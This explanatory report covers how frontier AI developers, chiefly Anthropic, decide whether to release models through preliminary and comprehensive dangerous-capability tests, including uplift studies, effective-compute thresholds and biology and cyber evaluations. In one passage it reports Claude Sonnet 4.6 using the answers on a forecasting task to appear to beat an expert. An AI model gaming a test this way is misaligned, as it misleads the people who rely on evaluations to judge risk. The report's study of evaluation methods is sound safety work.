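# Preliminary and comprehensive capability testing in decisions to release frontier AI models

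## Why dangerous capabilities are tested in two tiers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that roughly matches or exceeds the capabilities of the best in existence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies build them. Before releasing a new model to people outside the company, these developers usually test whether it could seriously help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Many also test whether it could carry out AI research by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a document in 2025 describing how they plan to manage such risks. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

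Tests for dangerous capabilities commonly come in two tiers. A quick, mostly automated preliminary assessment determines whether a new model needs a closer look. If so, a comprehensive assessment gathers evidence on whether the model is dangerous enough to need stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), one edition of the rules the company followed from October 2024 to February 2026, describes this split most explicitly.

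### What the tests measure

Most of the test scores that developers publish have little to do with danger. A product benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as repairing faults in real software, on which a developer wants a high score because customers want a capable product. A dangerous-capability test measures how far a model could take someone towards serious harm, so a low score is reassuring. Some tasks serve both purposes. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, includes SWE-bench, a well-known set of software repair problems, as a rough gauge of how well a model can act on its own.

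Safeguards, the measures that limit harm from a capable model, need their own tests. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out misuse, limiting who gets access, and protecting the model's files against theft. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company's published account of the models and their testing, covers safeguards and capabilities separately. When Anthropic sent Opus 4 a large set of plainly prohibited requests, about 98% of the responses were harmless. That figure measures how readily the model helps with such requests, but a model that refuses may still be able to answer. Anthropic therefore ran many of its biological capability tests on versions of the model without refusal training.

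Biology also shows how much a written test can differ from the real task. Frontier models have outscored experts on written questions about laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether that knowledge would help a beginner in the laboratory. It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time, with the models' safety filters off. This was an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a dangerous task, or a safe substitute for it, with and without a model.

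Only 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it finished the core tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group tended to get further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (some hindrance) to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence that AI did not have a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence about whether it had a modest one.

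In cyber security, the short tests are "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles that involve getting past a computer system's defences or finding hidden information. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has expert-level challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded on them 73% of the time. Each puzzle tests a single skill, but a real attack combines dozens of steps, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break through. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The simulation is still easier than a real attack because no defenders respond to the intrusion.

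The slower, more realistic test was much less alarming than the written scores in the laboratory trial, but it largely confirmed the short tests in the cyber case. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk. A developer with only the quick result does not know whether a slower test would confirm it or be much less alarming.

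### From scores to thresholds

Developers connect test results to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic set no threshold for cyber attack capabilities but promised to keep assessing them.

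A developer can still release a model that reaches a threshold, but must first have better safeguards in place. Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. ASL-2 was the baseline for all its models when it wrote this edition of the policy, and ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model.

No test directly measures whether a model can "significantly help", or whether it meets any of the other thresholds, so the developer has to argue from indirect tests to a conclusion about what the model could do in the real world. Developers usually try to rule a threshold out, which means showing with enough confidence that the model has not reached it. For several reasons, this is harder than reading off a test result.

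A model's score depends on how hard the tester tries. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools, extra computing time or further training. A test with little elicitation can make a capable model look harmless, and a more patient attacker may find abilities that the tester missed.

The model also keeps changing while the testers work. Training produces checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model at particular moments. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and found that some did better on weapons-related tests while others did better on cyber or autonomy tests. To be cautious, it gave its decision-makers the scores achieved by any checkpoint, not just the final version.

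For misuse by people with few resources, release is what matters, because they need access to the model. But companies also use new models themselves, which is called internal deployment, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that some risks can arise before release. A well-equipped adversary could steal the model during training, and a highly autonomous model might take unexpected actions even in a controlled setting. Testing just before release would be too late for these risks.

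### Why full testing cannot happen every time

The main reason for testing in two tiers is time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can finish a set of mostly automated benchmarks within days. Closer examination of a model that may be near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if testers find something worrying. Realistic human trials are so demanding that the Forum doubts developers can run them for every model. It suggests running them periodically to learn about AI in general.

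Anthropic allowed itself about a month for a comprehensive assessment and the decision that follows. Some of that work requires specialists who are hard to find. For Opus 4, biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days red-teaming the model, which means deliberately trying to get harmful results from it. Anthropic also ran an uplift study on weapons planning. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days each, and Deloitte graded their plans.

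New versions of frontier models appear every few weeks, and many are modest updates. Part of the reason, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is that the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI responded by building a growing set of automated evaluations, which software runs and scores without expert judgment on each answer. It also uses occasional expert-led "deep dives" to check that the automated evaluations measure the right things.

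A developer that ran comprehensive tests on every version of a model would have to either delay its releases or make the tests less thorough. Anthropic ran into the second problem. Its original 2023 policy required comprehensive testing after every three months of accumulated improvements, and Anthropic later reported that this pace pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. A company that wants to release models quickly also benefits from fewer comprehensive tests, but Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because an eight-week laboratory trial would take up most of a three-month cycle before anyone had analysed the data.

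The results of slow tests also go out of date. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, but its results weren't published until February 2026. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. A 2026 model got some of the choices right that the older models had got wrong. The trial's reassuring result may therefore not apply to current models, and developers need a quick, regular check to notice when an old result no longer holds.

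Doctors similarly screen many people with a cheap test and send those with a suspicious result for a full diagnosis. They accept false alarms because missing a disease is worse, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may likewise send more models for full testing than need it. The comparison is imperfect because a screening test looks for signs of the disease, while Anthropic's preliminary assessment measured how far a model had advanced since the last one to receive full testing. If that earlier model was already close to a threshold, a small advance could be enough to cross it.

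### The path from test to release

Under Anthropic's policy a new model went through these stages. Other developers divide the work differently, but the logic is similar.

1. Preliminary assessment: testers compare the new model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment. If the difference is small, the model needs no further capability testing and can go to release under the existing safeguards.
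2. Comprehensive assessment: specialists gather evidence on whether the model is safely below each threshold, and have to make a case on four separate points.
3. Capability decision: the company's leaders judge whether that evidence rules the thresholds out. If it does, the existing safeguards remain. If it does not, the company treats the model as though it had crossed.
4. Safeguards decision: for a model in the second group, the leaders judge whether the stronger safeguards are in place and good enough. Further capability testing has to confirm that the model does not need stronger ones still.
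5. Release.

The third stage puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a model can end up with stronger safeguards even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. It had not determined that the model had reached the weapons threshold, but could not rule it out. Sonnet 4, a weaker model, stayed at ASL-2.

### Not every release gets a comprehensive assessment

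Anthropic's policy requires a comprehensive assessment when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one to receive it, which Anthropic defined by a jump in test performance or six months of accumulated improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, can also order one at their discretion. For any other model, "no further testing is necessary". The Claude 4 system card describes the requirement more broadly, stating that the policy "requires comprehensive safety evaluations prior to releasing frontier models", which could lead readers to think that every new frontier model undergoes the full set of tests.

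Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) records that the policy required no new capability tests for Claude Opus 4.1, for example, because the model met neither part of the definition. Anthropic released it in August 2025, about three months after Opus 4, under the same ASL-3 safeguards as Opus 4. Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated tests, but it did no uplift studies or expert red-teaming and did not ask its government partners to test the model before release. On one set of 35 cyber challenges, Opus 4.1 solved 18 and Opus 4 solved 16.

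The safety case for Opus 4.1 thus rested largely on Anthropic's earlier work on a different model, plus evidence that little had changed since. This is reasonable for a single small update, but less so as updates accumulate, because many small changes can add up to a large one even if none seems notable on its own. The six-month limit partly guards against this.

Anthropic has since replaced the policy but still compares new models with earlier ones. In 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, begins its discussion of the capability tests by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, the most capable model then generally available.

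## How a preliminary assessment decides whether full testing is needed

Anthropic's preliminary assessment measured how far a new model had advanced beyond the last fully tested one, not whether it was dangerous. Section 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the edition in force from May 2025 to February 2026, sets out the rules for this comparison.

### The "notably more capable" test

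Anthropic promised to run preliminary assessments "routinely", on new models and, as needed, on existing ones. The point of comparison was always the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment, even if the company had released others since. A model counted as "notably more capable" than that one if it met at least one of two criteria:

- It did notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defined as an increase of 4x or more in effective compute.
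- Six months' worth of finetuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Finetuning is further training that adapts a model after the main training run.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment of a model that met neither criterion. Section 3.1 did not give the officer the power to waive one. But the officer was also responsible for judgment calls about interpreting the policy, and so could influence whether a borderline model met the criteria.

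The two criteria covered different kinds of progress. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, and effective compute measures improvement at that stage. Developers then improve the model's performance with finetuning, better prompts and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Anthropic had no metric for these later improvements, so it counted months instead. Better prompts and scaffolding also increase what people can do with a model that is already on sale, so it could need a new assessment.

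### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a poor guide to ability on its own, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. Effective compute accounts for both training compute and improvements in algorithms. If a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with K times the training compute, effective compute has grown by a factor of K. Actual training compute may have grown by much less if the developer found a more efficient way to train the new model.

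To work out K, a developer needs to know how quickly test scores rise with compute. Suppose each doubling of training compute adds 6 points to a model's score on a set of automated tests. A gain of g points then corresponds to g/6 doublings, so K = 2^(g/6).

| Gain over the last fully tested model | Doublings | Increase in effective compute | Comprehensive assessment required? |
|---|---|---|---|
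| 8 points | 1.33 | about 2.5x | No |
| 12 points | 2 | 4x | Yes |
| 16 points | 2.67 | about 6.3x | Yes |

Only 4 points separate the first row from the second, so small measurement errors can change the outcome. If the true rate were 5 points per doubling instead of 6, a 10-point gain would equal 4x rather than 3.2x, and the developer would have to run a comprehensive assessment.

Test scores are also noisy. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 on a set of creative biology questions and Claude Opus 4 scored 0.47, each with a margin of error of 0.09. In the invented example, if two scores each had a 9-point margin and their errors were independent, the difference between them would have a margin of nearly 13 points. That is more than the distance from no progress to the trigger. Combining many tests reduces this noise, and Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets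 from areas such as coding and science.

Tests also have a ceiling. Once a model answers nearly everything correctly, even a large advance adds only a point or two, and a developer that kept assuming 6 points per doubling would badly underestimate the advance. The 4x figure looks more exact than the method behind it. Anthropic described measuring effective compute as an open research question and said it might switch to a similar metric later.

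### Why the comparison model matters

Suppose a developer releases two updates, each scoring 8 points higher than the model before. Each update represents about a 2.5x increase in effective compute over its immediate predecessor, which is too small to require a comprehensive assessment. But the second update is 16 points, or about 6.3x, ahead of the last fully tested model, so it does require one. A developer that always compared a model with its immediate predecessor could keep releasing such updates indefinitely without a comprehensive assessment, and five of them would multiply effective compute by about 100.

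Anthropic's choice of comparison model rules this out, but it still allows an increase of just under 4x. If the last fully tested model was 3x away from a capability threshold, a 3.5x update would cross it without triggering full testing.

The 2023 policy set this buffer at 6x, so a model that just met the requirement would still have been 1.5x short of the threshold after growing by 4x. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was too immature to predict the precise buffer with confidence. In a review published at the same time and included in its running log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged that testers had not explicitly designed the evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and had instead used empirical observations and rough predictions.

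Two looser protections took its place. As part of each comprehensive assessment, testers had to forecast informally how much results would improve before the next one. And if a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could, but did not have to, limit further training to less than the usual 4x until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready.

A model could also come close to both criteria without meeting either. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after pretraining had been worth about 3x a year in effective compute, or about 1.7x over six months. Combined with an increase of just under 4x in pretraining, that would put a model up to about 6.9x ahead of the last fully tested one. Under the old three-month limit, the gap would have been up to about 5.3x, within the 6x buffer. This arithmetic is rough, and it overstates the gap if the automated tests already pick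 up some of the later improvements. Still, it suggests that Anthropic gave up the fixed buffer just as the longer interval made one more useful.

### From three months to six

Anthropic (2023) introduced the first version of the policy in September 2023. In October 2024, the company extended the testing interval from three months to six to give its testers more time for each round. It also explained a small breach of the policy, in which testers had finished their most recent round of evaluations three days late. According to Anthropic, the extra days let them refine their elicitation and produce better evaluations.

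Some evidence suggests that testers had been short of time. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A team in a hurry would be likely to take such shortcuts, although Anthropic did not blame the deadline. A three-day delay would not by itself justify three extra months, so the argument for the longer interval depends on whether testers used the time to do better work.

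The new policy also changed what the interval measured. The old policy appeared to require each round of testing to finish within three months of the end of the last, which is hard to plan for when nobody knows how long a round will take. Under the new policy, the interval determined when a comprehensive assessment was due, and testing and the resulting decision should "ideally" finish within about a month. The time between two completed assessments could therefore grow from three months to about seven, or more if testers missed the one-month target.

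Anthropic estimated that training compute grew 4.2x a year from 2018 to 2024 and that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by a further 2.8x a year, for combined growth of nearly 12x a year. At that rate, effective compute grows by 4x in just under seven months. A developer moving at the average pace would therefore have met the six-month and 4x criteria at about the same time, and the 4x criterion would have mattered mainly when progress was unusually fast.

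When Anthropic published the new rules, one critic objected to the word "routinely" because the policy set no date for the preliminary assessment, and a comprehensive assessment becomes due only after a preliminary one shows that a criterion has been met. The critic wanted a plain promise of a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already included this promise and that the objection was contradictory. The critic agreed that Anthropic surely intended six months, but wanted wording that showed exactly what the company had committed to.

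The critic was right about the wording, but the criteria differ in practice. Anyone can tell when six months have passed, but nobody knows that a model has gained 4x in effective compute until someone runs the tests. A model in internal use could therefore pass the 4x mark well before the next preliminary assessment.

The same critic thought six months was fine for the models of 2024 but would become uncomfortable as models got closer to being dangerous and progress sped up. Testing the final version of every model before release would be safer in principle, but it would bring back the delays and rushed tests that the two tiers were meant to avoid. Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the two criteria. It requires a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months, plus a separate analysis whenever the company releases a "significantly more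 capable" model.

### Releases that fell below the trigger

After the comprehensive assessment of Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic released four models between August and November. It gave only the last one the full set of tests.

| Model | Release | "Notably more capable"? | Tests for dangerous biological capabilities | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | Automated only | ASL-3 |
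| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | Automated only | ASL-3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Not stated | Automated only | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | Automated tests, uplift trials and expert red-teaming | ASL-3 |

Opus 4.1 was the simplest case. Because the model already had ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic concentrated on checking that it did not need ASL-4, the next level up. Anthropic skipped tests on which earlier models had reached the ceiling. On the remaining tests, Opus 4.1 scored close to Opus 4, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. It solved an average of 18.4 of 42 difficult software problems, against 16.6 for Opus 4, but did worse on several AI research tasks. Anthropic also ran lighter versions of its other safety tests, including an automated audit of the model's behaviour in 1,160 simulated conversations.

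In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that there has to be some threshold for full testing, since a trivial update should not require it. Mowshowitz thought it very unlikely that this update had crossed an important line, but wrote that the criteria "seem a little loose" in practice. The post also quoted a report from Windsurf, a coding software company, of a much larger improvement than Anthropic's headline scores suggested. On Windsurf's test of junior developers' work, the step from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 was about as large as the step from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. Coding is only one of the relevant domains, but the report shows that the apparent size of an update depends on the test.

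A quick comparison can make a model look less capable than it is. On a long virology task, Opus 4.1 scored 0.67, below Opus 4's 0.72. Anthropic described this reassuring result as slightly poorer performance. A month later, it explained that the score was lower because testers had not used a version of the model without refusal training. There is no sign that this affected the release decision, since the other biology scores barely moved.

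Sonnet 4.5 was a harder case. Anthropic reported that it outperformed Opus 4.1 on many evaluations, with meaningful improvements in finding software vulnerabilities, but concluded that it was not "notably more capable". The six-month limit had not passed, so the conclusion depended on the 4x criterion. Anthropic did not give an effective-compute figure in its account of the decision, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model was to 4x.

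Some of the biology scores were high in absolute terms. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic regarded a score below 0.5 as ruling out the ASL-3 weapons threshold and a score above 0.8 as positive evidence that a model had reached it. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 and 0.88, compared with previous bests of 0.85 and 0.75. On a separate set of virology questions, it scored 39.7%, slightly below Opus 4.1, but human experts average 22.1%, so the results could not show that any of these models lacked the ability.

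Anthropic responded by giving Sonnet 4.5 ASL-3 safeguards, a step up from Sonnet 4's ASL-2 safeguards, without determining that the model needed them. This made the lack of a comprehensive assessment much less worrying, because more testing for the ASL-3 threshold could only have shown that weaker safeguards were enough. The remaining risk was that the model needed ASL-4 safeguards. To assess that risk in biology, Anthropic relied on automated tests, without uplift studies or outside expert red-teaming. It said it could confidently rule out ASL-4.

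Anthropic was more cautious about one of those tests, the creative biology questions, and treated the result as weak evidence. The questions have no clear pass mark, so testers could only check whether a model did about as well as earlier ones. Anthropic warned that this kind of reasoning can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold.

For Haiku 4.5, a smaller and faster model, Anthropic used automated tests to rule out the ASL-3 threshold directly. The model scored 0.76 on one of the two long virology tasks, well above Sonnet 4's 0.60, but 0.17 on the other, far below Sonnet 4's 0.58. An average, such as effective compute measured over a mix of tests, would have hidden both differences. Anthropic judged the overall results good enough for release under ASL-2. It did not ask government partners to test the model beforehand, because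 it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model.

Opus 4.5 did get a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic said this was because the model performed strongly across many evaluations, but the six-month period since the assessment of Opus 4 had also ended by late November. The results help in judging the preliminary tier. Across the biology tests as a whole, Opus 4.5 performed as well as or slightly better than Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. In an uplift trial with experts, however, it was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models. Participants scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors, although they still made some that would have caused their protocols to fail.

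The uplift trial therefore showed a difference that was hard to see in the other scores. If a future model improved in the same way within six months of a comprehensive assessment, it could easily pass a preliminary assessment based on automated tests. This is only one trial, but it is better evidence of what preliminary assessments can miss than the smooth releases of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, because nobody ran the slower tests on those models that might have contradicted the automated ones.

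### How misses combine

A dangerous model that passes the preliminary assessment never reaches the comprehensive one, so the errors of the two assessments add up. Suppose the preliminary assessment flags 90% of dangerous models and the comprehensive assessment detects 95% of those it receives. Together they catch 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. Out of 100 dangerous models, 10 would go to release without a comprehensive assessment, and the comprehensive assessment would miss another 4.5.

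These percentages are invented, and real ones would be very hard to measure without a large collection of models known to be dangerous. But the example shows that improving the preliminary assessment would help most. A perfect comprehensive assessment would raise the total only to 90%, while raising the preliminary assessment to 99% and leaving the comprehensive one unchanged would bring the total to about 94%.

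If the 95% describes how well the second tier detects dangerous models in general, multiplying the two figures assumes that the tiers make their errors independently. This is unlikely to be exactly true, because testers may use the same prompts and tools in both tiers, and a model whose abilities are easy to bring out will tend to do well in both. The assumption makes little difference in this example. The total could be as high as 90% if the tiers tended to miss the same models, and would be 85% if they always missed different ones.

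Shared errors matter more when a developer tests repeatedly. If errors were independent, only 1% of dangerous models would get past two preliminary assessments in a row. But if testers missed an ability because of a lasting weakness in their methods, they would probably miss it again.

Testing for change rather than danger also has a weakness that the example leaves out. If the comprehensive assessment of the earlier model was wrong, the mistake would carry over to every later model below the trigger. The biology assessments of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 both relied on the uplift studies and expert red-teaming that Anthropic had done for Opus 4. The six-month criterion limited how long such a mistake could go unchecked.

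## What a comprehensive assessment has to show

Once a preliminary assessment had flagged a model, section 3.2 of Anthropic's 2025 policy required testers to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Those enhancements include finetuning, better prompts and scaffolding. A model just short of a threshold would not meet this standard if ordinary progress in those enhancements could bring it to the threshold.

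The standard includes some headroom for later improvements, because a customer could make a model more capable through Anthropic's own finetuning products, or someone could steal the model and improve it in the months after testing. The headroom covers only "widely accessible" techniques, meaning those that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. Anthropic did not say how much headroom was enough, and admitted that these improvements were very difficult to estimate.

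### The four parts of the case

The testers' case had to cover threats, evaluations, elicitation and forecasts.

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, how they would do it, where they would get stuck without AI, and what damage would follow. For each threshold, testers had to make a compelling case that they had mapped the most likely and most serious threat models. They also had to argue that they had not overlooked one that carried substantial risk, which is difficult because the claim concerns things nobody has tested.

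For the main weapons threshold, Anthropic assumed attackers who had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. It compared what they could achieve with full access to the model against what they could have achieved using the online resources of 2023. The fixed date matters because testers who compared each new model with the previous year's resources, which already included that year's models, could miss a gradual rise in risk.

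Anthropic's choice of threat models also led it to concentrate, within the weapons threshold, on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. For Claude Opus 4, the company ran no chemical tests of its own and drew on analysis by AISI and its American counterpart. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluated nuclear and radiological risks and shared only high-level results with Anthropic. Outsiders can therefore examine the biology evidence in far more detail than the evidence on the other risks.

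Evaluations had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Testers also had to explain the results and check that they reflected the model's ability rather than a fault in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, appeared to beat an expert's result on a forecasting task in two attempts, but when Anthropic read the records it found that the model had used the answers. Faults that make a model look less capable than it is are more dangerous than ones like this, because they make the model look safe. In its autonomy tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found grading failures and formatting problems that could have affected scores. It concluded that they did not change its overall findings, partly because it had run every test 30 times and usually reported the best result.

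Elicitation had to match what realistic attackers could do. Anthropic told its testers to assume that attackers might steal the model or find a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Testers therefore had to use versions without that training. At a minimum, they had to finetune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They also had to consider what attackers might gain from scaffolding, further finetuning and expert prompting. The 2023 policy had allotted a fixed 1% of compute to this work. The later version asked testers to match the efforts of likely adversaries, which reflects the actual risk better but is harder for outsiders to check.

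Finally, the informal forecasts had to cover how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. If a model scores 45% on a test with a 50% cut-off, but testers expect better tools to add 10 points before the next round, the score does not support the case, even though it is below the cut-off today. Anthropic included a forecast like this in a survey about Opus 4.6, which asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding. None thought so in the end, although five had first given answers suggesting it could.

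Forecasting was the weakest part of the case. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to improve its forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk, which implies it could not yet.

### How the two tiers differ

Anthropic used both tiers of assessment in February 2026. It gave Opus 4.6 a comprehensive assessment, which included uplift studies and more than a dozen expert red-teamers. It gave Sonnet 4.6 only a preliminary assessment because that model was not notably more capable than Opus 4.6. The table shows the differences under the policy in force at the time.

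| | Preliminary assessment | Comprehensive assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the model notably more capable than the last fully tested one? | Is the model far enough below every capability threshold? |
| Comparison | The last fully tested model | The threshold itself, judged through expert scores and control groups |
| Methods | Automated tests and a six-month clock | Automated tests, long tasks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies |
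| Who does the work | Mainly Anthropic's own testers | Anthropic's testers, outside specialists, trial participants and government partners |
| Time | Usually days | Ideally about a month, including the decision |
| Model version | Several checkpoints (for Sonnet 4.6, one without refusal training) | Several checkpoints for automated tests, and often an earlier version without refusal training for slow ones |
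| Standard of proof | Less than a 4x increase in effective compute and less than six months of improvements | A compelling overall case, with strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills |
| If the model meets the standard | No further capability testing | Existing safeguards stay in place |
| If it does not | Comprehensive assessment | Anthropic treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold |

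The tiers are less separate than they appear in the table. Uplift studies and red-teaming take so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Opus 4.6, then used automated tests to argue that this version was about as capable as the one it released. The results therefore applied to the released model only if this quick comparison was right. A preliminary assessment also depends on a quick comparison being right.

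### The biology tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's May 2025 assessment of Opus 4 shows how the different types of evidence fit together. The company wanted to know whether the model could give a beginner both the knowledge and the practical help needed to acquire and use a biological weapon. It withheld some cut-offs and results because they were sensitive, but published enough for outsiders to follow most of the reasoning.

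The easiest evidence to gather came from automated questions. One set was the multiple-choice virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which later models also took. The cut-off was the experts' average score, which the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten, so the test could not help to clear Opus 4. Anthropic also used four parts of LAB-Bench, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, with a cut-off of human-level performance on all four. Opus 4 reached that level on three but was well below it at interpreting figures.

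Anthropic also used 33 questions about biological weapons written by Deloitte's specialists. Outside experts marked the model's answers by hand, comparing them with answers that people with different levels of training had given in 2024. The threshold was to match or beat experts on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27 of the 33. Opus 4 did so on 17, well short of the threshold, but Anthropic considered the marking unreliable, and Sonnet 3.7 had scored 18. The result is fair evidence that Opus 4 did not have expert knowledge across the whole subject. It does not show whether the model knew the particular facts an attacker would need, or whether a beginner could have used them.

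Longer tasks test whether a model can apply its knowledge. Anthropic developed two of them with SecureBio, Deloitte and the scientific consultancy Signature Science. In each, the model had to design a workflow for acquiring a dangerous virus and write the laboratory instructions, with every part correct. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on the other. A score above 0.8 counted as positive evidence of danger, and a score below 0.5 would have ruled the threshold out.

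The 0.83 was the best of five attempts. This is a cautious way to estimate what a model can do, but a real attacker might not know which attempt was right. On Anthropic's creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but reached 0.81 when testers took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considered the average more faithful because an attacker could not have picked out the correct answers. The long tasks also end with a document whose instructions nobody carries out, so a high score shows that the model can plan the work, but not that a beginner could do it.

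Red-teaming can reveal strengths and weaknesses that fixed tasks don't cover. The Deloitte specialists who spent three days with Opus 4 tried versions with and without refusal training, and looked for where an attacker would get stuck. They judged whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm, without using a numerical cut-off. They reported substantially higher risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Specialists can recognise a subtle mistake or a dangerous shortcut that an answer key would miss. But their verdict depends on their experience and on the conversations they happened to have, so another team might reach a different one.

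The uplift study measured the effect on people directly. One group of 8 to 10 participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon using only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte gave their plans these average scores:

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1x |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70x |
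| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53x |

Anthropic judged that a ratio of 2.8x or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5x or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8x, but Anthropic concluded that it was too close to that cut-off to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This caution was reasonable, because if the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, well within its margin, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of about 2.9x.

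The study could not have reached the 5x cut-off, because the internet-only group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4x. Anthropic offered an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, the study could not have reached it either, since the largest possible gap was 75 points.

The groups were small, and a written plan does not show whether its writer has the hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence to carry it out. Anthropic acknowledged that such trials are much weaker proxies for real-world scenarios. All participants, including those who used Opus 4, made critical errors. Still, the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven companies to have reported such a study.

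The tests of Opus 4 thus gave mixed results. The model fell well short on the weapons questions, did well on the long tasks, and came close to the cut-off in the uplift study. Anthropic could not show that it was safely below the threshold.

Anthropic argued that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, although not every test supported this. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the long tasks, too high to rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic therefore relied on other evidence, mainly the uplift study and Deloitte's view that Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7. But the uplift study had used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the conclusion. The conclusion was a reasonable judgment, but someone who gave more weight to the long tasks could have disagreed.

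### Why a low score is stronger evidence than a high one

All of these tests are proxies that measure something safer or easier to test than the danger itself. Anthropic divided them into rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, and rule-in tests, which can provide evidence that it has crossed the threshold. Most were rule-out tests. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they typically involve uplift studies.

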